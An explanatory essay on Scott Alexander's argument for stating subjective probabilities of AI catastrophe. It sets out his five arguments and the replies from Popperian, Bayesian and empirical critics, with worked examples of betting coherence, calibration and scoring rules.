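# Scott Alexander's defense of subjective probabilities for AI catastrophe

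## The essay, the quarrel it joined and two meanings of probability

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in spring 2024, defends putting a percentage on an event that will happen once or never and that nobody can model well, such as a landing on Mars or the destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence. Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog has a large following among people interested in forecasting and AI risk. He later worked on AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of fast AI progress, which he discusses with Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, in the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) released a reading of the essay on 5 April 2024. In the podcast's running order it follows a post of 11 March, so Alexander probably published it between those dates.

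Alexander starts from an uncontroversial case. An urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, so the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone who doubts this can test it. Drawing 100 balls, putting each one back, will give between 31 and 49 white ones about 95% of the time. With 10,000 draws, the share of white will fall between 39% and 41% about as often. Even excessive precision is meaningful here, because roughly thirty million draws would be enough to tell 45.11782% from 45.1%.

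A 45% chance of people landing on Mars before 2050 is a claim about an event that can't be repeated. Alexander grants that anyone who put the chance at 45.11782% would sound like a loon, and he asks on his critics' behalf why a plain 45% is any better. The same question applies to a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, but people cite such figures when they argue about what governments should let AI companies do.

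That question contains two doubts. The first is whether a probability for such an event means anything, and the second is whether anyone's particular figure is reliable enough to be given weight. Alexander devotes most of his five arguments to the first, though he also appeals to the record of good forecasters. Some of his most serious critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, raise the second.

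### Frequencies and credences

A frequentist probability is the share of cases in which an outcome occurs over many repetitions of the same process. A subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 stating how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. Both readings can satisfy the axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933, which make probability theory formally a branch of measure theory. The subjective reading is older than AI forecasting. In *Bayesianism and Scientific Reasoning*, the philosopher Jonah Schupbach writes that people read probability as a guide to rational confidence from the beginning, although objective and physical ideas drove much of the later mathematics. He also writes that the Bayesian interpretation, which builds on that reading, is quite controversial.

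The two readings agree about the urn, so anyone who knows its contents and nothing else relevant should have a credence of 40% in drawing white. They differ when there is no series of trials to count. A strict frequentist can't assign a probability to AI destroying humanity this century, because this century happens only once. A person can always report a credence, but she then has to explain why it is more than a feeling expressed as a number.

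Frank Ramsey in Cambridge in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in Italy soon afterwards gave the best-known answer, which is to treat a credence as a price because credences guide bets. Someone who gives an event 60% should regard 60 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If she also gives 60% to the event not happening, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each outcome, $1.20 in all. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens.

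If her two credences are *p* and *q*, her net result is 1 − *p* − *q* dollars in either case. If they add up to less than 1, a bookmaker buys both tickets from her instead, and she loses 1 − *p* − *q* dollars. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if *p* + *q* = 1. Philosophers call a set of credences coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss, and de Finetti showed that coherent credences must follow the ordinary rules of probability.

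This has some bite on AI. Consider a person who gives 20% to AI destroying humanity this century and 10% to humanity dying out this century from any cause whatever. She would pay 20 cents for a ticket on the first and sell a ticket on the second for 10, and she ends up at least 10 cents down however the century goes. (Nobody would be around to collect if either ticket came good. The bets are a thought experiment about consistency.)

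Coherence rules out probabilities that contradict each other, but it doesn't help in choosing among the rest. It is coherent to put 1% on extinction and 99% on survival, but also 20% and 80%, or 99% and 1%. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013), the computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a related complaint about de Finetti's theorem and the related Cox's theorem, both of which derive the probability axioms from conditions on rational reasoning. He argues that the theorems establish that some probabilistic model exists but leave open whether a useful one does. Davis had automated reasoning and models of human thought in mind, but his point also applies to a person's probabilities about AI, which can be perfectly coherent and still badly wrong.

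### Keeping score

A forecaster needs a track record to show that her probabilities are more than coherent. The record can show whether she is calibrated, meaning that the things she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Calibration is again a matter of frequency, but the frequency describes the forecaster's predictions rather than Mars or AI. Nobody can rerun the years to 2050, but if someone has made two hundred predictions about unrelated one-off events, anyone can count how often they came true at each stated probability.

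Calibration alone is easy to achieve and doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. So is one who gives 60% on five of the days, including all three wet ones, and 0% on the other five. Only the second forecaster helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.7² = 0.49 on each wet day and 0.3² = 0.09 on each dry day, for an average of 0.21. The second scores 0.16 on each wet day, 0.36 on each of the two dry days when she gave a 60% chance of rain, and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.12.

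A 20% forecast of an AI catastrophe would get a Brier score of 0.04 if the catastrophe didn't happen and 0.64 if it did. A single score is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, and after a catastrophe there might be no one left to calculate it. So evidence of forecasters' skill has to come from other questions.

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar enough to supply a first estimate. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class. If 30 of the last 60 new rocket designs failed on their first flight, the base rate is 50%, and a forecaster adjusts from there for what she knows about the particular rocket. The method depends on people agreeing about which cases belong in the class, and they disagree about this for AI.

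### The quarrel over p(doom)

The AI dispute centres on p(doom), the nickname for a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI. A year later he used it there sceptically, warning that an organisation that raises money to save the world may be a poor place to ask for a p(doom). The term remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI.

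Speakers often mean different events by p(doom). Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that one person may mean AI killing everyone within five to ten years and another may mean within 80 to 200. Estimates still differ in this way. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a figure above 10% in September 2026, he meant extinction within a decade. A month later Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50%, assuming somebody builds artificial superintelligence. A reader can learn almost nothing about how far the two men disagree by comparing these figures.

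King wanted people who work on reducing the risk to drop the term entirely. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* records that the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda has declined to give an interviewer his own figure. He had little confidence in his answer and thought the custom of asking makes off-the-cuff numbers look more important than they are. Neither complaint depends on frequentism, since King and Nanda can accept that credences are meaningful and still find this one unhelpful.

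Alexander had already argued the question in March 2023 against the economist Tyler Cowen of the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen argued that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuel use had much idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI either. He wrote that existential risk from AI was a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and that society should go ahead with AI.

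In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reduced this argument to the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He asked readers to suppose that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and hardly anybody would conclude there was nothing to worry about.

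Alexander then looked for a better version of Cowen's case. Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely kill off humanity, so the base rate is low and only a strong argument should move anyone away from it. One could count a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and get a base rate of about 0%. Alexander replied that a different reference class gives a base rate of about 100%. By his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded the one it came from about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and wiped out its predecessor each time.

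The second class is weaker than he suggests, since a species can also disappear by gradually evolving into its successor, without being exterminated. But his argument doesn't need the class to be sound. He wanted to show that choosing a class is as hard as answering the original question, and simple arithmetic supports him. If someone splits her trust between the two classes, whose rates are 0% and 100%, her estimate equals the share of trust she puts in the second. A share of a third gives 33%, and a fifth gives 20%. Counting more inventions or hominins won't tell her what that share should be.

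Cowen might instead have meant that extinction has a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes, but listing outcomes does not make them equally likely. If it did, anyone could lower the estimated danger from the aliens as far as she liked by adding harmless possibilities, such as that they are missionaries, scientists or long dead. A lack of proof does not make a probability zero either. Alexander recalled doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between humans, when nobody had studied the question.

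Alexander's reconstructions omit one part of Cowen's argument, which these objections don't refute. Cowen also wrote that destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated world works, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they continue. He may well be right that forecasters are biased in this way. If so, a forecaster has reason to lower her estimate somewhat, but not to refuse to make one.

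Alexander ended by asking Cowen for a number, since "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. His own rule was that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true, and his example was the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" He argued that anyone who gives a different figure must know something and should say what it is. Alexander wrote a follow-up on this rule for subscribers, and a commenter disputed the rule in *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), a thread on the forum The Motte.

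Alexander's opponents in the spring 2024 essay are harder to identify. He names none of them and refers only to people on social media. He puts one of their claims in quotation marks, that people use probability "as a substitute for reasoning". The wording is close to the title of Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *Probability Is Not A Substitute For Reasoning*, but Alexander does not mention Landau-Taylor.

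### Alexander's own number

In the reply to Cowen, Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%. In the 2024 essay he gave 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100. He may not have meant the 20% as a serious estimate, because it appears in a joke. He offers to say "shmrobability" to anyone who objects to the word "probability", then lists three of his own: 17% that Joe Biden is impeached, 66% that people land on Mars before 2050, and 20% for AI. Some of the essay's numbers are clearly only illustrations, since the 17% comes from an example he made up a few paragraphs earlier, and he had put the Mars landing at 45% at the start of the essay.

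The 20% looks sincere, because he has since stood by it. In *My AI Opinions*, a list of his forecasts published on 11 June 2026, Alexander (2026) recalls having given a 20% p(doom) before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. He does not explain the drop from 33% in either the 2024 essay or the 2026 list. The two figures are compatible, because the 33% from 2023 has no end date, and extinction at any time must be at least as likely as extinction before 2100. He may also just have become less worried.

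The 2026 list shows how much p(doom) depends on the definition of doom. Alexander defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the effort companies now put into safety, he estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. If companies did only what normal commercial incentives encourage, he would say 50%. If those first AIs do not eliminate humanity, he estimates a 30% chance that they permanently curtail its potential some other way, for instance by serving an abhorrent regime. His p(doom) is therefore either 20% or 44% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), depending on whether outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship count as doom.

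He also thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. Taken at face value, that should lower his p(doom) from 20% to about 12%. He keeps it at 20% because he thinks that pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and that they mostly delay the danger without lowering p(doom). His actual estimates with and without the possibility of a pause are a few points on either side of 20%, and he rounds both to 20% because, he jokes, people get angry at numbers like 18%. He concedes that he may be too attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low, which is a good reason to treat his 20% as approximate.

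## Alexander's five arguments and the objections to their logic

Alexander's 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay opens by arguing that percentages tell people more than the word "unlikely" does. A figure as approximate as his 20% is worth stating only if that is true. He imagines NASA, the European Space Agency and SpaceX hiring a team to judge whether people can reach Mars by 2050. The team finds serious flaws in every planned rocket and, without building a formal model, reports that a landing is unlikely. Nobody would call that report meaningless, but people will ask how unlikely a landing is. Even "very unlikely" is imprecise, since it describes both reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. The team leader could invent and explain a phrase for each degree of unlikelihood, but it would be simpler to say 5%.

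The difference between a 25% chance and a 5% chance can change a decision, even though "unlikely" describes both. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on a Mars habitat that will earn $10 billion if people land and nothing if they don't. The habitat is worth $2.5 billion on average if the chance of a landing is 25%, but only $500 million if it is 5%, so the company should probably build it only in the first case.

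Someone who says "about 20%" is being no more precise than someone who says "fairly unlikely", and she is much easier to understand. This answers the objection, which people often raise, that a percentage implies more precision than anyone has. Alexander replies by citing studies of calibration and of the final digits in superforecasters' estimates, but he hardly needs them here.

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, and Ben Chugg, a doctoral student in statistics, have a better objection. They answered all five of Alexander's arguments in June 2024, in episode 69 of their podcast *Increments*. Masrani accepts that beliefs come in degrees, and he is happy to rate his own on a ten-point scale like those doctors use. He objects to calling the rating a probability, because people then compare it with numbers that come from counting things. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, he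 complains that a Bayesian without data can always substitute beliefs and keep calculating.

Masrani's favourite example is *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century as about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet. The asteroid figure draws on astronomers' counts of asteroids, but Masrani thinks the AI figure is a guess that looks more authoritative because it appears beside the asteroid figure.

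### One number for three coins

Alexander's second argument is that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of knowledge behind it. He asks for the chance of heads from a fair coin, then from a coin that may be biased in either direction, and finally from an unidentified process, perhaps a die or a presidential election, whose outcomes he has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without saying which is which. The answer is 50% every time, although the person answering knows a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unidentified process.

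Ordinary speech also leaves out how much evidence supports an answer. Alexander answers "no" whether he is asked if vaccines cause autism or if drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent studies support his answer about vaccines, while he rejects the monkey blood claim because nobody has ever suggested it and it would be weird if it were true. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask him.

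In the notes to *#69*, Chugg and Masrani call it insane for 50% to mean both "equally likely" and "I have no idea". They are right that the number alone doesn't distinguish the two, but the probabilities of repeated events can. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and nothing is known about a second, so that every chance of heads *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. (Thomas Bayes made the same assumption in his original essay, as *Bayes' Ball Statistics* explains.) The chance of heads on the first toss is 1/2 for both coins. The chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin, but for the unknown coin it is the average of *p*², which is 1/3.

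After one head, the fair coin still has a 1/2 chance of landing heads again, but the unknown coin's chance is 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3, because the first head was evidence that it is biased towards heads. After ten heads in a row, the unknown coin's chance of another is 11/12, while the fair coin's is still 1/2.

So a single probability is enough for someone betting only on the first toss, but not for someone who could wait. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents. Nobody should buy it for the first toss of either coin, since it is worth only 50 cents. Seeing one toss of the fair coin before deciding wouldn't help the buyer. With the unknown coin, she has a 50% chance of seeing heads, which would make a ticket for the next toss worth about 67 cents, a profit of nearly 12 cents. Being able to watch first is therefore worth almost 6 cents to her on average.

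Philosophers call the missing quantity resilience, meaning how little new evidence would change a probability. The fair coin's 50% is highly resilient and the unknown coin's isn't. If waiting is safe, someone whose 20% estimate of AI catastrophe might become 2% or 60% after a year of research has a much stronger reason to fund that research before acting than someone whose 20% would barely move.

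Alexander is impatient with critics who want "meta-probabilities", or probabilities of probabilities, which he says are well defined only in toy situations. But people can state how resilient a probability is without them. The two coins differ in an ordinary probability, the chance of heads given that the last toss was heads, and a person can likewise say what her figure for AI would become if some particular thing happened. So Alexander's answer that people can ask is a good one, as long as they do ask. Often they can't, because the person who could explain the 20% isn't there when a newspaper prints it or an economist multiplies it by the value of the future. This seems to me the sound part of Masrani's complaint about Ord's table.

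Some philosophers would include the uncertainty in the credence itself, by giving a range such as 5% to 50% or by declining to give any figure. *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle* (Lingamneni, 2014) examines a problem for this view, Roger White's Coin Puzzle. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so your credence covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. She writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. She tosses the coin and it lands showing "true".

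The claim is now true if and only if the coin landed heads, so your credences in the two must match. Either you no longer have any idea whether a fair coin landed heads, or you now have a precise 50% credence in a claim you know nothing about, because of a toss that gave you no information. White took this as a reason to reject ranges. Lingamneni thinks a frequentist can dissolve the puzzle, and that it supports people who suspend judgement. Either way, a range is not obviously safer to report than a number.

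### Samotsvety's 17%

Alexander next asks what good forecasters are good at. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters who win contests, make money on prediction markets and advise paying clients. Suppose a client asks whether Joe Biden will be impeached, and they say 17%. Alexander lists four things that make this number better than 38% or 99.9999%:

- It is calibrated, and a client who rounded Samotsvety's figures to 20% or flipped them to 83% would lose some of that calibration.
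- Prediction markets, experts and other top forecasters, working independently, would arrive somewhere close to it.
- It rises when news makes impeachment more likely and falls when news makes it less likely, by amounts that most people find reasonable.
- People who act on it do better. An oil trader who relies on Samotsvety's numbers will, over the long run, beat one who picks numbers at random or always adds five points.

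Alexander thinks the natural name for such a number is the chance of the event happening. If someone accepts all four points but still says the number isn't really a probability, he offers to call it a "shmrobability" and asks only that she treat it exactly like a probability.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to the word, but it goes slightly too far in speaking of *the* chance. The 17% is a good number for people who know what Samotsvety know, but a congressional aide who has heard the party leaders' plans might say 90% and be just as well calibrated. Two calibrated weather forecasters can likewise give different chances of rain for the same day.

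The reply also works only for estimates that have the four properties. Clients can check Samotsvety's calibration because the team has answered many questions that have since been settled. Expressing the risk of AI catastrophe as a percentage doesn't make the estimate equally well calibrated, even if it comes from the same team. Determining whether the estimate has the four properties requires examining forecasters' records, not the meaning of "probability".

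### Quoting Bengio

Alexander argues that people reason first, sometimes for hundreds of hours and sometimes for two seconds, and then arrive at a probability. He therefore rejects the complaint that they use probability as a substitute for reasoning. A formal model still requires judgement, because several models usually fit a problem and someone has to decide how much to trust each.

Alexander has in mind an exchange in which one person argues at length that AI is safe, another replies that Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 20%, and the first is outraged at getting a number in answer to an argument. He compares this with telling a climate sceptic that climatologists believe in global warming. The sceptic doesn't get an argument either, but she learns that well-informed people have arguments she may have missed, and she can go and read them. Bengio has explained his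 reasons in papers, blog posts and interviews.

The comparison is fair to Bengio, but climatologists largely agree with one another, while AI researchers' estimates run from 0% to 99% and beyond. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out this range and compares the researchers to cardiologists who read the same scans and disagree just as widely. Quoting Bengio alone is more like quoting one of those cardiologists. His opinion is still evidence that the danger deserves attention, since he knows the field very well, but it is weak evidence that the probability is 20% rather than 5%.

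Chugg and Masrani would rather hear reasons than a number. Chugg imagines two analysts who put the chance of nuclear war at 1 in 10 and 1 in 50. They will immediately ask each other why and discuss arsenals, alliances and incentives. Chugg sees no point in attaching a new number when they finish. The notes to *#69* also quote Michael Story, who has written about superforecasting, on the pandemic. According to Story, Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's adviser, found that some of the most useful material he received explained how the situation worked and contained no forecasts.

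A minister needs to know how a virus spreads before she can choose what to do about it. But she also has to decide how many hospital beds to pay for, and she can't do that from an explanation without quantities. The two analysts would have the same problem if a government asked them how much to spend on shelters.

### Starting from no knowledge

Alexander's last argument concerns AI. Engineers know roughly how rockets work, and political analysts know who controls Congress, but hardly anyone knows much about the future of AI. He agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment, and hold those more lightly than a weather forecaster's probability of rain tomorrow. He still thinks a percentage is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. Without one, Bengio or Sam Altman would have to say that catastrophe is a little likely, but not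 super likely, but more likely than that.

He also applies the rule from his reply to Cowen and concludes that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This doesn't follow, because the answer depends on how the possible outcomes are listed. If ignorance means dividing the probability equally, then splitting the future into "destroyed" and "not destroyed" gives destruction 50%, but splitting it into "destroyed", "much better" and "neither" gives it a third. Giving each of the three outcomes 50% would be incoherent, since they would add up to 150%. Alexander had made much the same point in his reply to Cowen, when he argued against giving each of a hundred outcomes 1%.

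Alexander's example of an unidentified process doesn't support his argument here. The listener in that example says 50% because Alexander has hidden which outcomes he called "heads", so she has no reason to think "heads" is more likely than "tails". The meanings of "destroyed" and "not destroyed" are known, so that reason for saying 50% doesn't apply to them.

Alexander doesn't need the 50%. He says people object to it because they already know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted for eons, which should make anyone start with a low probability. They also know that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a trivial invention is, so they can't simply count inventions. Each person weighs this knowledge and arrives at an estimate, and Alexander asks only that they state it.

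The LessWrong post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* questions whether all this knowledge brings people's estimates any closer together. Its author accepts Bayesian reasoning, in which a person multiplies her starting odds by the likelihood ratio, a measure of how much better one theory predicted the evidence than its rival did. Suppose one person starts at 20% for AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 4, and another at 1%, or 1 to 99. If the theory that AI ends in disaster and the theory that institutions keep it safe both predicted the last few years equally well, the ratio is 1 and neither person's estimate changes. With an asteroid, by contrast, telescopes supply evidence that would bring almost any two astronomers' estimates together.

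A commenter replied that people who argue about AI catastrophe are mostly arguing about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and that everyday events provide plenty of evidence about those. The author answered that evidence helps only if the rival theories make different predictions about it, and that the same news can push their supporters' views in opposite directions. The commenter seems right that the theories could make different predictions about the years before a catastrophe. But the evidence can't settle much unless their supporters write down in advance where those predictions differ. Until they do, a person's probability estimate may depend more on her starting point than on anything she has observed since.

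### Popper against Bayes

Chugg and Masrani base their objections on the philosophy of Karl Popper, and say they are not defending frequentism. Popper held that people learn by guessing and then trying to prove their guesses wrong. In his view, failing a test can eliminate a theory, but no amount of favourable evidence makes it more probable.

Masrani supports this with Popper's idea of a statement's content, which is everything that follows logically from it. "It is Monday and it is raining" has more content than "it is Monday", and is less likely to be true. A statement that can't be false, such as "it is raining or it isn't", has a probability of 1 and conveys no information. Scientists want theories with a lot of content, so Masrani concludes that they want improbable theories, and that Bayesians, who want probable ones, have the goal of science backwards.

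But a Bayesian doesn't have to prefer probable statements to improbable ones. She wants the right degree of confidence in whichever statement she is considering, and she can find a bold theory far more interesting than a safe one. A forecaster asked about AI catastrophe can't improve her score by answering an easier question instead, such as one about the weather.

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani says people should make decisions by proposing courses of action, criticising them as hard as they can, and choosing the one that best survives. If several survive, they should keep going until only one does. This is a sensible description of how a good committee works, but it gives little help to a committee that runs out of time with two proposals left, one better if the danger is large and the other better if it is small.

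Chugg and Masrani defended their position shortly before the 2024 US election in a three-hour debate with Liron Shapira, a software engineer and podcast host who thinks AI is likely to end in catastrophe. Shapira appealed to Solomonoff induction, in which an ideal reasoner considers every computer program that could have produced her observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts accordingly. No real computer could do this, but Shapira thinks human reasoning succeeds to the extent that it approximates this ideal. Chugg and Masrani had already discussed a similar argument in *#70* with the finance journalist Richard Meadows, who came on to defend Alexander.

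Chugg replied that all the difficulty lies in the approximation, since people think of new ideas and nobody knows how they do it. Masrani added that the supposed laws of rational belief rest on Cox's theorem, which assumes that a number can represent any degree of belief, and that he is free to reject this assumption. Both replies seem fair. An ideal that nobody can compute doesn't help us judge whether Bengio's 20% is closer to it than someone else's 2%.

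Shapira made a stronger argument with a hypothetical coin. A drunk at a party tosses an ordinary-looking quarter ten times, gets an unremarkable mix of seven heads and three tails, and announces that this coin always produces that sequence. His theory fits the tosses perfectly, while a fair coin had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing them. Shapira asked which theory a Popperian would prefer. Masrani said he would toss the coin again. When pressed to answer without another toss, he and Chugg both called the drunk's theory implausible because of what they know about coins and how thumbs flip them. Shapira said he would call that a prior probability, and put the chance of a normal coin at about 97%. Chugg pointed out that all three had given reasons, and Shapira had then added a number.

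The advice to toss again works well for coins. Researchers can also apply it to parts of the AI question, such as by testing whether a training method makes a model deceptive. But they can't run repeated trials of the catastrophe itself, and governments have to choose policies before all the tests are done.

Shapira then offered to bet his $1,000 against their $10 on the election and let them choose the side. Chugg said he would take the bet. Accepting makes sense only if his side has more than about a 1% chance of winning (10 ÷ 1,010). Chugg himself said that he would stop wanting the bet at some point if Shapira kept lowering the $1,000. If that point were $30, his credence would be about 25%, by the same reasoning that Ramsey and de Finetti used. Chugg didn't mind this arithmetic, but he objected to giving the result the same name as a figure that statisticians calculate from data.

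Shapira also proposed a bet on the end of the world. Chugg and Masrani would give him $1,000 now, and he would repay double, plus interest, if the world still existed in twenty years. Ignoring the interest, the bet is fair to someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe by then, and a good deal for a lender who thinks the danger is nonsense. The conversation moved on before Chugg or Masrani accepted.

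By this stage the disagreement had become much narrower. Shapira said that prediction markets give well-calibrated probabilities for one-off events such as invasions, for which nobody has a statistical dataset. Masrani agreed that some such forecasts succeed up to about a year ahead, though he suspected that many were easy. He denied conceding anything important, but Shapira thought he had conceded almost everything. Masrani had at least given up the claim that numbers without a dataset are always meaningless, and his remaining objection was that AI catastrophe lies much more than a year away.

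## Critics who accept such probabilities but distrust them for AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in July 2024. They largely agree with Alexander's essay, which they cite as refuting the idea that giving a one-off event a probability is wrong in principle. They object on empirical grounds, because they think the existing estimates of extinction risk from AI are extremely unreliable. They think governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates, but they don't mind academics making such forecasts or companies using them.

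These critics argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can count past cases, work from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgment.

Car insurers estimate risk from past cases, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to forecast, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the term "superforecaster", thinks reference classes still help. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had done so, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

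Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction much more unusual than that. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the risk, which he believed nobody had tried before. He granted that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented and that some of his classes might only be analogies. Alexander had the same problem in his earlier reply to Cowen, where one reference class gave 0% and another gave 100%.

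A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. No human has seen an impact cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from how impact frequency varies with energy. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate the energy needed to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computation a machine would need to match a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind this estimate far shakier than those for asteroids, and the estimate doesn't address loss of control.

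The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgment. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that the forecasters gave and found speculation that anyone might produce, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and kill everybody by accident. They conclude that these forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's. This goes a bit far, since someone can know a lot about how companies train AI without having a quantitative model of extinction. But a reader who sees only the number can't tell whether it is based on such knowledge.

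### Who has to justify the number

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard than a tipster at the Kentucky Derby, who doesn't have to explain a prediction to anyone. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm people and companies who use such models now, to guard against a risk that may not exist.

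This is a good reason to demand an explanation along with a number, but the demand may apply to both sides. If AI companies are exposing everyone to a 5% chance of death, people never agreed to that risk and can reasonably ask someone to justify letting it continue.

Regulators also act without good probabilities in other fields. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security website, describes a widely held view that precautionary regulation can be justified when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Under this approach, called maximin, a government picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't need an exact probability, but it needs agreement about which policy has the worst possible outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, so they would not accept that restriction is the cautious choice.

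They have since made their standard more specific. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they write together, argued in May 2026 that a government intervention needs more justification the more it

- restricts activity because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated,
- burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and
- bypasses the normal processes of government, for instance by emergency declaration.

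They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. By this standard, a general ban on powerful models would need far more justification than a voluntary test before a model's release.

### Exaggerated tail risks

A government might trust the forecasters with the best records even if they can't explain their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tail risks (harmful but very unlikely events).

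They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. This score penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, each would need about a trillion forecasts.

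The numbers are so large because G's fault hardly affects her score. She is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and then by half a percentage point on average. Misstating a probability by an amount *d* adds *d*² to the expected Brier score, which averages about 0.00003 over the events she gets wrong and 0.0000003 over all of them. Meanwhile, scores typically vary by about 0.2 from one event to the next. Finding such a small difference in so much noise takes a huge number of events. (The published figures ignore constant factors. Including them gives about two billion for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score.)

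But much of the difficulty comes from how the example is set up. If F and G predicted the same events, most of the noise would affect both scores equally and cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. F and G would disagree about only a thousand or so of those events. An examiner who suspected G of exaggerating small risks would ask her only about small risks.

Suppose someone assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events that are really one-in-a-million. She expects three of them to happen, but almost certainly none will. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so 300 questions are enough to cast serious doubt on her figures. The same test would take about 3,000 questions for someone who says 0.1%, and only 14 for someone who says 20%.

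A set of rare-event questions can therefore show whether a forecaster exaggerates, but no such set resembles AI extinction. Someone who overestimates the chance of volcanic eruptions may still have a sound view of AI, and someone who forecasts eruptions very well may have picked up an inflated figure for AI from her friends. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a forecaster who has a superb record on elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, and this is a better argument than the one about F and G.

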